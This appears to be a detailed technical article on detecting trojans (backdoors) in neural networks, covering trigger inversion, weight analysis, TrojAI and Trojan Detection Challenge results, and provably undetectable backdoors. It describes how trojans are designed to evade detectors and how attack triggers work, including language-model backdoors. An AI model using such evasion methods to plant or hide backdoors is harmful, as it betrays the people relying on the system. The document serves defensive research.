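### What a held-out test does well

A held-out test gives a good estimate of the error on ordinary pictures without any assumptions about what happens inside the network. It also exposes a trojan whose trigger is common. If 1% of the test digits had the bright pixel, the network's error would rise from about 0.5% to about 1.5%, an increase of 14 standard errors.

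Ordinary tests catch poisoning that causes obvious errors. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a system that many users train together, in which poisoning 10% of the training data could make the system misclassify a target class 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues expected that a validation set would reveal the problem and that nobody would deploy such a system.

If nobody is trying to set off the trojan, and the pictures in use come from the same source as the test pictures, the average error is also the right measure. A trigger that appears in one picture in a million causes at most one extra mistake per million. But q can change after the test. An attacker who puts a yellow note on a stop sign raises q to nearly 1 for every car that passes that sign. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) raise the same concern that inputs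 very rare in a language model's training can become much more likely in use, especially if an adversary chooses them.

### Trying every possible trigger

If a trigger is very simple, a tester could feasibly try every candidate instead of waiting for the trigger to appear. A 3×3 patch fits in 26 × 26 = 676 places on a 28×28 picture. If each of its nine pixels is either black or white, there are 2⁹ = 512 patterns, which makes 346,112 combinations of pattern and place. Trying each on 100 digits takes about 35 million runs, or about an hour at 10,000 pictures a second. The search would also cover the single-pixel trigger, since the patterns include one white pixel with eight black ones.

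With 256 grey levels per pixel, the number of possible patterns rises to 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹, for each position of the patch. Testing them all in one position would take about 150 million years at a million patterns a second. The tester also doesn't know that the trigger is a 3×3 patch. This count excludes other possible triggers, such as reading glasses, a faint wave across the picture or a slight warp.

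These numbers overstate the difficulty if the trojan also responds to imperfect copies of its trigger. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to respond to a black and grey square, and the trigger still worked when they turned its grey pixels white, so the two-colour search could have found it. If each correct pixel raised the target label's score a little, the tester could set the nine pixels one at a time, in 9 × 256 = 2,304 trials. If the score rose only when all nine were correct, the tester would have to guess among 5 × 10²¹ patterns.

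How much work a search takes therefore depends on how sharp the trojan is, which the experiments on trigger strength left open.

### The precedent of aircraft software

Reliability engineers ran into the limits of testing long before anyone planted a trojan in an image classifier. Two papers from 1993 examined whether tests could show that software meets requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight.

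Butler and Finelli use the same arithmetic as above in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a program fails on each input with probability p, its chance of failing at least once in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. They considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, a mission has 360,000 inputs, so p can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testers would have to run a system at that limit for 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would need 114 years.

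Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of extrapolating from bugs that engineers have already found and fixed. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended this trend and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last.

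Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident an observer should be in a program that has never failed. Suppose it has run for t₀ hours without a failure and the observer knows nothing else about it. On their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, testers would have to run it for a billion hours without a failure. Other evidence, such as the developer's record with similar programs, can add some confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found it far too weak to make up for the missing test hours.

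They also explain why engineers can't shorten the test by making it harsher, as they might with a mechanical part. A part that survives heavy loads will probably survive light ones, because its behaviour changes continuously with the load. A program, however, may fail only on a particular combination of inputs that puts no unusual strain on it. They therefore regard software stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs, not as a measure of reliability.

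Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the testing software and the method for deciding which outputs are correct can be trusted. They still consider their basic message valid, but deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can establish. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

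Both 1993 papers assume that test inputs resemble those in operation, so testers who waited long enough would eventually see the failure. However long they waited, they would not see the failure caused by the bright-pixel trojans.

### Stress tests and subgroups

A stress test of an image classifier uses altered pictures, for example with blur, rotation or stickers. It can reveal a trojan only if one of the alterations is close enough to the trigger. A tester who happens to put yellow squares on stop signs needs very few pictures. A trojan that works on 90% of stickered signs has only about a 1% chance of failing on two in a row, if the results are independent. If the trojan were weakened to a success rate of 10%, the tester would need 29 triggered pictures for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

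Testing with more pictures doesn't reveal a trojan if they show the wrong object. When Chen and colleagues tested their face-recognition network with glasses other than the trigger pair, the trojan never activated. Some changes to the pictures can even hide a trojan. Mirroring them almost completely disabled one of Li and colleagues' triggers.

Testers can also break down the results by subgroup, such as class of sign or kind of weather. This works if the trojan lowers accuracy in a group they think to check and that group has enough pictures to distinguish the loss from chance. It might have exposed the network with the bomb trigger, which lost accuracy mainly on speed-limit signs.

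The all-to-all digit trojan would have passed a check of this kind. In Gu and colleagues' figures for each digit, the poisoned network's error was higher than the honest network's for three digits, lower for four and the same for three. The largest increase was for the digit 4, from 0.20% to 0.40%, or about two extra mistakes in a thousand pictures. A subgroup of pictures with a bright corner pixel would have exposed the trojan, but the collection contains no such pictures.

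### Searching for inputs that cause a failure

An adversarial search can find a trigger that no ordinary picture contains, provided that getting closer to the trigger changes the network's scores and the search can make the right kind of change. For example, if the trigger is a pair of glasses, a program that slightly alters single pixels is unlikely to find it.

A successful search doesn't prove that a network has a trojan, because searches also find patterns that force a label on clean networks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with language models. A search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and it may miss others because it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the best solution.

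Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of a hard search, a network that computes SHA-256. This standard cryptographic function turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate. Treating the output as random gives 2⁻²⁵⁶. A search would fail to find a trigger that depended on such a function, and cryptographers have constructed triggers of this kind.

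### Estimating the probability of a rare output

This example suggests that estimating how often a failure occurs may sometimes be easier than finding one. Wu and Hilton tested the idea on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. For each distribution, they picked 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model would output with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

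One group of methods uses importance sampling. The program draws inputs from a new distribution r that makes the output more common, and corrects for this by weighting each input x by p(x)/r(x), where p is the original distribution:

Pr[f(x) = t] = average over r of (p(x)/r(x)) · 1[f(x) = t]

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target token t and 0 otherwise. If an input is 1,000 times as common under the new distribution as under the original, each success with it counts as a thousandth of a success. The program still has to find some inputs that produce t, because the estimate is zero if it finds none.

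The other group, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an input that produces the target token. The best of these methods records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

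Importance sampling did best overall, and the recombination method also beat plain random sampling. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which also removed any estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a tester in practice wouldn't have those probabilities. They tested the same models without the adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tended to overestimate their probabilities.

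Parulekar and Liu's own method searches activations in stages, each time keeping only those closer to producing the target token. It was less biased, but it badly underestimated the probability of some outputs because real activations did not follow the distribution it assumed. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error is worse. In a safety test, an overestimate wastes effort, while an incorrect estimate of zero makes it look as if there is no problem.

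For a trojan, the larger problem is choosing the input distribution. On the original digit pictures, the bright pixel has a probability of zero, so even a perfect estimator would return zero. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to every input that could occur in use. But if each pixel takes one of 256 levels at random, an exact nine-pixel trigger has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², which is trillions of times lower than that of the rarest outputs in their experiments.

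Activation extrapolation has another weakness if the trojan uses a direction that is inactive on all ordinary inputs, as in the linear example with three numbers. The third number is zero in every recorded picture, so it is also zero in every recombined one, and the method would give the same estimate for the clean and trojaned classifiers.

### Forecasting from milder cases

Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour from how close ordinary queries come to causing it. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so each query has some probability p, which they call the elicitation probability, of producing a given behaviour, even if it didn't do so in the test. They take the ten queries with the highest p and extrapolate to the highest p expected among many more queries. They assume that −ln of the highest p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold.

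For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability p of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 3.1 for 10,000 queries and 2.0 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%.

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They did not test forecasts for sets of queries more than 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set, and they assumed that queries in actual use come from the same distribution as those in the evaluation.

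A trojan can break both this assumption and the extrapolation. No ordinary digit picture contains even a faint version of the bright pixel, so the ten riskiest pictures would probably be badly written digits, and extrapolating from them would reveal nothing about the trojan. The method is more likely to work if ordinary data contains weak versions of the trigger, because a weak trigger can sometimes activate the trojan, as Chen and colleagues' coloured dots did at half strength.

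Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples needed to measure the elicitation probability of a single query. They alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and reweight the answers as in importance sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

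Such small probabilities matter when users can ask again. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. But the method measures how answers to a given query vary, so it cannot reveal the effect of a trigger missing from that query. Even innocent rewording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

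Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead vary the prompt and search for severe behaviour in stages. Their program generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, and varies them to reach the next level of severity. If one in ten prompts at each stage reaches the next level, a random prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the sixth level, yet each stage needs only a modest number of prompts.

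They used this method on 12 language models to estimate how often answers become extremely long, and on ten of those models they also estimated how often answers become repetitive. An estimate took as few as 200 runs. The probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use. Length and repetition also suit the method because they vary by degree. With a perfectly sharp trojan, every prompt without the trigger would get the same severity score, so the program could not identify which prompts were closer to setting it off.

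## How well do purpose-built detectors find trojans?

A held-out test uses only a network's outputs on ordinary pictures. Researchers have built detectors that also use the network's weights to search for a trigger or for statistical traces of a trojan. In contests on purpose-made image networks, the best detectors gave a trojaned network a higher suspicion score than a clean one more than 90% of the time. Detectors do worse when the attacker poisons as few pictures as possible, and many also flag clean networks.

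### Searching backwards for a trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for a small pattern that forces one label on many pictures. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, published in 2019. As Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe it, a candidate trigger consists of a pattern p and a mask m. The pattern gives a colour for every pixel. The mask gives every pixel a number between 0, which leaves the picture x unchanged, and 1, which replaces it with the pattern:

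altered picture = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The search needs a few clean pictures. For a candidate label t, a program applies the mask and pattern to pictures from the other classes and calculates

Σ loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ · size of m

The first term falls as the network gives label t to more of the altered pictures, and the second rises with the size of the mask. The program then works out how each number in m and p affects the total, adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Ordinary training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

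For every label, Neural Cleanse searches for a small mask that makes the network assign that label to other images, then checks whether one mask is unusually small. In a road-sign network with the yellow-square trojan, a mask about the size of the square can be enough to make the network label stop signs as speed-limit signs. Making it label them as warning signs should take a much larger mask, because the trojan doesn't help with that change.

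That check requires an outlier test. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, use a standard one in a newer detector. It compares each value s with the median over all labels:

z = 0.6745 · (s − median) / MAD

MAD is the median distance of the values from their median. The constant makes z comparable to a number of standard deviations if the values follow a normal distribution. Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes of 12, 60, 72, 75, 78, 80, 82, 84, 88 and 95. The median is 79 and the MAD is 6, so the smallest mask has a z of −7.5 and stands out. The mask of size 60 has a z of −2.1. If a clean network's smallest mask had that score, a detector with a threshold of 2 would raise a false alarm.

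Running a search for every label is slow. Reese and colleagues describe a faster version called K-Arm, which works on one label at a time and favours labels whose triggers are already small or shrinking quickly. It reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another older scanner. It also chooses the next label partly at random, so that it can return to one that started badly. In one trojaned network, for example, the target label's trigger was larger than many others until the fifth round of the search.

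The penalty on the mask makes the search favour small triggers. A trigger such as a colour filter or a slight warp changes the whole picture, so the search may find nothing unusual even if the trojan works perfectly.

### Looking for a trojan in the weights

Weight analysis looks for trojans in a network's weights, without running the network. The researcher first collects reference networks, some known to be clean and some known to have trojans. For each layer of each network, the researcher computes statistics such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The researcher then trains an ordinary classifier to use these statistics to distinguish clean networks from trojaned ones, and applies it to the suspect network.

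In the three-weight example, the trojan raised the largest weight from 1 to 10, so a list of maximum weights would reveal it. Real networks are seldom so simple, but one team found a similar trace in the last layer, which has a row of weights for each label. If a trigger works on pictures from every class, the weights in the target label's row tend to have an unusually large sum. This is probably because the network has to assign that label to pictures with any class's features, as long as the trigger is there.

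Comparing weights between networks is difficult because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged, so weights in the same position in two networks may have different functions. One solution is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. According to Reese and colleagues, sorting the weights raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit networks trained from random starting weights, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for transformers that classify German road signs. But it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNets in one TrojAI round. Networks in that round typically started from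 the same published weights, so a weight's position carried useful information, which sorting removed.

| Method | Access to the network | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Outputs only | Labelled pictures | An error rate |
| Trigger inversion | Weights, to compute gradients | A few clean pictures, much computing time | A candidate trigger |
| Weight analysis | Weights | Many reference networks | A probability of a trojan |

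A candidate trigger is more useful than a probability because someone can test it on new pictures. Inversion often needs reference networks as well. A team at SRI International, a research institute, ran the search many times, measured the shape and colour of each recovered pattern, and trained a classifier to judge which patterns were planted. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of reference networks.

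### How TrojAI built and hid its test networks

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, research began in 2020, and the final report came out in January 2026. The detectors had to work on finished networks because securing public training data is often impractical, according to the programme's web page, IARPA's *TrojAI*.

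NIST trained 19,264 networks for the programme, about half of them with trojans. In most rounds, it published a training set with the answers and kept the test and holdout sets private. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines without internet access. This prevented teams from inspecting the test networks by hand or using their detectors to send back information about them.

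A team could submit a new version of its detector about every 12 hours, though, and adjust it based on the last score. NIST kept the holdout set to check how closely this tuning had fitted a detector to the particular test networks. Reese and colleagues report that overfitting remained a constant problem.

NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* documents the first round, which had 1,000 networks for training detectors and 100 for testing them, in three architectures. Each network sorted invented traffic signs into five classes. NIST made the pictures by pasting the signs onto photographs of roads, with varying weather, angles and zoom. The networks classified more than 99% of ordinary pictures correctly. The triggers were single-colour polygons with up to 12 sides, placed on the sign.

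A software bug left two of the 100 test networks without a trigger, although they were labeled "poisoned". If the scoring included both, a perfect detector would have had an AUC of only about 0.98.

In later image rounds, NIST put up to four triggers in a network. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. To teach a network such a condition, NIST also trained it on correctly labelled images that contained the trigger but didn't meet the condition. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole picture, which challenge any detector that looks for a compact patch.

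### Scores in the image rounds

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p over all networks, where p is the probability the detector assigns to the correct answer. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69, and one that assigns 99.9% to a wrong answer gets a penalty of 6.9 for that network. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and the programme later switched to the AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the networks.

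A detector can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. In August 2020, a detector from an Indiana University team had an AUC of 0.71, well above chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19. It ranked the networks fairly well but often assigned high probability to the wrong answer.

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method. The object-detection networks both label and locate objects in a picture.

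| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

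The two methods' results come from separate analyses, so small differences between them mean little. Scores stayed about level in the first four rounds while NIST made the triggers more complicated, which suggests that the detectors improved at a similar pace.

The last three rounds show how much weight analysis depends on its reference networks. In August 2022, all the networks came from two architectures and one dataset, so the reference networks used to train the classifier closely resembled the test networks. In February 2023, NIST used several datasets and more architectures, and the AUC for weight analysis fell to 0.75, while inversion still reached 0.93.

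NIST trained many networks from scratch to make weight analysis harder. When an attacker instead adapts a published network, an investigator can subtract the published weights from the suspect ones and examine the difference. Investigators will sometimes have this advantage in practice, since people often publish adapted networks, but they need to know which original the attacker used.

### What made a trojan hard to find

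In the first round, NIST varied the architecture, the size of the trigger and the share of the target class's pictures that were poisoned. None of the three correlated strongly with the detectors' errors. But the poisoned share was always at least about 5% of the target class, more than ten times the 0.4% that was enough for the checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10. The result therefore doesn't show that the amount of poisoning is unimportant.

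Over the whole programme, Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked well when the architecture or source data changed. But they were extremely sensitive to other factors, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the network's accuracy and the kind of trigger. An attacker can vary all of these, so a detector tuned on NIST's networks may do worse on someone else's.

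Ordinary mistakes also caused false alarms. If a network often confuses two signs, a search easily finds a pattern that makes the network mistake one for the other, even if nobody planted a trojan. NIST therefore trained its networks to be highly accurate and made them more resistant to adversarial examples. Detectors still raised false alarms, partly because some clean networks had natural trojans.

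Network size mattered most for weight analysis. Detection became less accurate as networks grew, even with the dataset and trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a trojan over many weight changes, each too small to stand out. They add that larger networks produce more statistics, so the classifier trained on those statistics needs more reference networks to avoid overfitting. A shortage of reference networks may therefore explain some of the decline.

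Inversion searches for a trigger step by step, so it works only if patterns close to the trigger also change the network's output. One of the TrojAI teams designed an attack that changes how quickly the output varies around triggered pictures. The attack bypassed gradient-based inversion without making the trojan less effective, so how sharply a trojan responds affects how easily a detector can find it.

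### The programme's verdicts

Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as networks grew. They found weight analysis fast and effective on smaller networks when reference sets were available, but much less so on large, complex ones.

Detection methods transferred poorly between kinds of data. Neural Cleanse can make a pixel slightly more yellow and check whether the classifier becomes more likely to output the target label, but words can't be changed in such small steps. To use inversion on text, one team had to represent each unknown word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary, adjust the proportions, and then work out which real word each mixture stood for. Detectors for other domains needed similarly extensive changes.

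The programme also concluded that removing a trojan completely without damaging the network is still an unsolved problem. In the removal rounds, NIST scored each repair with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack success rate removed × share of clean accuracy kept

A repair that halves the attack success rate without reducing accuracy scores 0.5. On image classifiers, simple weight pruning scored 0.52, and the best method Reese and colleagues describe scored above 0.9. But that method corrects activations as the network processes each picture, so the trojan may remain in the weights. Even a repair that stops the known trigger may leave other patterns that produce the target label, as the work on alternative triggers showed.

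Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They say that the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract ideas or conversational context as triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Several teams did reach a perfect AUC of 1.00 in a language-model round in 2024, but that round had only 12 test networks, and its triggers were fixed phrases. NIST had trained the phrases in so strongly that a model given the first word of a trigger would often complete the rest. The perfect scores don't show that the same detectors would find a trojan triggered by a topic.

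### Trojans that seldom work

Riaz and Yu weakened trojans partly because they expected a weaker response to be harder to detect. Reese and colleagues tested a similar idea on language models that NIST had trained but left out of its rounds because their trojans did not work reliably enough.

The first test used networks that answer questions about a passage of text. NIST had scored, from 0 to 1, how closely their answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's intended answers. A network needed a score above 0.75 to enter the original round, and most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers ran every detector submitted to that round on the rejected networks, and the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

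The second test used 12 larger language models in which every trigger succeeded less than 95% of the time. Four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 in the original round got widely varying results on these weaker trojans, and the worst result was no better than random guessing.

It is unclear why the two tests differ. In the question-answering networks, training on poisoned text may have left traces in the weights even when the trojan worked badly. The second test covered few networks, and a ceiling of 95% could include some fairly strong trojans. Both tests also used trojans that were weak by accident, and deliberately weakened trojans might leave different traces. Neither test included image classifiers.

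### Trojans built to evade detectors

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that included attempts to defeat particular detectors, which TrojAI's attackers did not try to do. All of the competition's networks classified images, from handwritten digits to German road signs.

The organisers first made their trojans harder to find. They trained a trojan into each clean network, with a penalty that kept the network similar to clean ones. They also trained each network to ignore patterns that merely resembled the trigger. The main detection contest used 3,000 networks, half of them with trojans, and competitors could train their detectors on a third of the networks.

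| Task | Neural Cleanse | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tell trojaned networks from clean ones (AUC) | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target label (correct) | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger (overlap with the true area) | 6.6% | 28.4% |

The winner of the detection contest computed simple statistics for each layer's weights and trained a classifier on them. This method worked well for three of the four image collections. The contest used small networks and had many reference networks made by the same process, so the result fits TrojAI's finding that weight analysis works best under those conditions.

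The near-perfect score may overstate how well the method recognises trojans. The organisers made the trojaned networks by training clean ones further, and the method may have partly detected traces of this extra training. A useful control would be clean networks given the same extra training on unpoisoned pictures.

Competitors had far less success in locating the trigger. The best method reached an overlap of only 28.4%, where overlap is the area that the predicted and true patches share divided by the total area they cover. A detector can therefore show with near certainty that a network has a trojan, and identify its target label, while locating the trigger only roughly.

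In another contest, competitors played the attacker, training 200 digit classifiers with specified trojans meant to evade three known detectors. Each trojan had to succeed more than 97% of the time. An entry's score was the highest AUC any of the three detectors achieved against it. Ordinary trojans scored 0.941 and the organisers' harder-to-detect ones scored 0.739. The winning entry scored 0.493, about the same as guessing.

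That contest's ranking was flawed because it rewarded entries for pushing a detector's AUC below 0.5. A detector with an AUC well below 0.5 is still informative, since reversing its answers gives a score above 0.5. Some entries exploited this flaw with two of the detectors, but Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own trojans after allowing for it. The third detector, which had been trained on some of the submitted networks, did fall to chance.

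In the final round, the organisers used one of the top three evasive methods to train 1,000 new networks, and competitors tried to detect the trojans. Neural Cleanse scored 0.603 and the other two older detectors scored about 0.49. Two teams scored a perfect 1.00, one of them with a classifier that worked directly on the weights. A trojan can escape every detector its maker tested and still be easy to find with a new one. The new detectors could likewise miss a new kind of trojan, since they were built for this method and nobody had yet designed trojans to evade them.

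### Lightly poisoned networks

Many detectors did well in tests on networks with far more poisoning than an attacker needs. Yang and colleagues looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked, then tested detectors on networks poisoned at that rate. UNICORN, an inversion method developed during TrojAI, found 95% of patch trojans when 5% of the training pictures were poisoned, but only 54% when 0.1% were. The detection rate of another method, BTI-DBF, fell from 100% to 72%.

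The researchers attribute missed trojans to the way detectors compare labels. Detection relies on the target label standing out, but some labels stand out naturally because their pictures are distinctive. With light poisoning, the trojan's effect can be smaller than these natural differences.

Class subspace orthogonalization suppresses the ordinary features of each class before comparing the classes. It first uses a small set of clean pictures of a class, often only ten, to learn which features in one of the network's later layers are needed to recognise that class. It then runs an existing detector with an added penalty whenever the candidate input resembles those features.

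The three-weight classifier shows why this should help. Ordinary speed-limit pictures use only the first two numbers, so a search restricted to directions those pictures leave unused can change only the third. An input of length 1 in that direction scores 0 in the clean classifier and 10 in the trojaned one. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers in general, assuming that each untouched label's weights are a combination of its own training pictures.

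The tests used CIFAR-10 and other image datasets. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results for triggers that work on pictures from any class. MMBD is a detector that searches for the input, however unnatural, that makes one label's score exceed all others by the largest margin. "With suppression" means with the new penalty. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts. A verdict on a trojaned network counted as correct only if the detector also named the right target label.

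| Detector | Clean networks | Patch, 0.1% poisoned | Warping, 5% poisoned | Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 52 | 54 | 56 | 74 |
| BTI-DBF | 0 | 72 | 34 | 4 |
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 90 | 26 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse with suppression | 70 | 100 | 54 | 4 |
| MMBD | 86 | 82 | 90 | 30 |
| MMBD with suppression | 96 | 92 | 88 | 76 |

The column for clean networks matters as much as the others. In this version of the test, BTI-DBF flagged every clean network, so its 72% on patches is little evidence that it can tell trojaned networks from clean ones. Neural Cleanse did well on patches, the kind of trigger it was designed for, but it wrongly flagged 28% of clean networks and missed every clean-label trojan.

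Each figure comes from ten networks, with five runs of the detector on each. Repeated runs on one network are not independent, so a single network could produce a gap of ten points. One network could therefore explain the drop from 90% to 88% on warping, but not the rise from 30% to 76% on the clean-label attack.

Detection was harder when the trojan affected only one class of picture. Yang and colleagues strengthened this kind of attack by also putting the trigger on pictures from other classes and keeping their correct labels, much as NIST had done. For the patch trigger, the detection rate fell from 94% to 48% for Neural Cleanse and from 96% to 70% for MMBD with suppression. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on pictures from many classes, and a model trained this way is less likely to have one.

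The researchers also tried to evade their own method with a trigger made from ordinary features of the target class, in this case pieces of a dog's face. MMBD with suppression still detected at least 90% of these trojans. Other attackers may find better ways to evade it, as competitors did with the detectors in the 2022 contest.

Heavy poisoning remains common in newer tests. Arazzi and Nocera published a detector in 2026 that trains a small add-on to push the network towards each label in turn. If the network already contains a shortcut to a label, the add-on should need only a small change that agrees closely with the existing weights. They measure the size of the change, E, and its alignment with the weights, C, convert both to z-scores across labels, and choose the label with the highest value of

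z(C) − z(E)

The detector does this twice, once with clean pictures and once with artificial ones generated from the network. In a test on 89 trojaned image networks, the two runs gave the same label 69.7% of the time, and that label was correct in 98.4% of those cases. When the runs gave different labels, the detector listed about two candidates, which included the correct label 63.0% of the time.

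The disagreement is useful because it shows the user that the answer is uncertain. However, the poisoning rate was 20%, 200 times the rate in the CIFAR-10 patch test above. Also, all 89 networks had trojans, so these figures measure how well the detector identifies the target label, but not how often it raises false alarms.

### Detectors in actual use

As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no publicly documented trojan planted in a deployed image classifier, and they write that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild". Experiments with TrojAI's detectors on networks from public repositories found no coordinated attack on a widely used system. People have uploaded networks that run malicious code on the user's computer, but those networks did not rely on hidden triggers. Most published cases of poisoned networks were demonstrations by researchers.

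This is weak evidence that trojans are absent, given how many the detectors miss in tests. It does suggest that they are much rarer than in the contests, where about half the networks had one, and rarity changes what an alarm means. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned networks and flags 10% of clean ones, which is consistent with an AUC of about 0.9. If one network in 1,000 has a trojan, a scan of 100,000 networks gives the following result:

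| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trojaned networks | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 clean networks | 9,990 | 89,910 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged networks have a trojan, so a user who discarded them all would throw away about 110 clean networks for each trojan caught. The chance that a network has a trojan falls from one in 1,000 before the scan to about one in 9,000 if it passes. Examining the candidate triggers could rule out some false alarms, but not those where a pattern really does force a clean network to output a particular label.

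## Can a trojan be proved undetectable?

A trojan can be proved undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions if someone builds it directly instead of planting it with poisoned pictures. Contests between attackers and detectors can't prove this, because they cover only existing detectors. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that certain trojans escape every detector that runs in a feasible time, including those nobody has invented yet.

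### What "undetectable" means

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

They define a trojan as a pair of procedures. The first, Backdoor, replaces the honest training program, Train, and produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. The second, Activate, uses the key to turn an input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite label:

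h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The two labels are +1 and −1. Activate can make a different change to each input, unlike a yellow square, which is the same on every stop sign.

The trojan is undetectable if no efficient test can tell whether a classifier came from Backdoor or from Train. Suppose a test A outputs 1 when it suspects a trojan, and let h be a classifier from Train. The definition requires the difference

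|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

to be negligible for every efficient A. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, much like the length of a key. Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power.

The definition has a weaker version, in which the tester can only run the classifier on inputs of their choice, and a stronger one, in which the tester can also read all its weights.

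### A secret checksum

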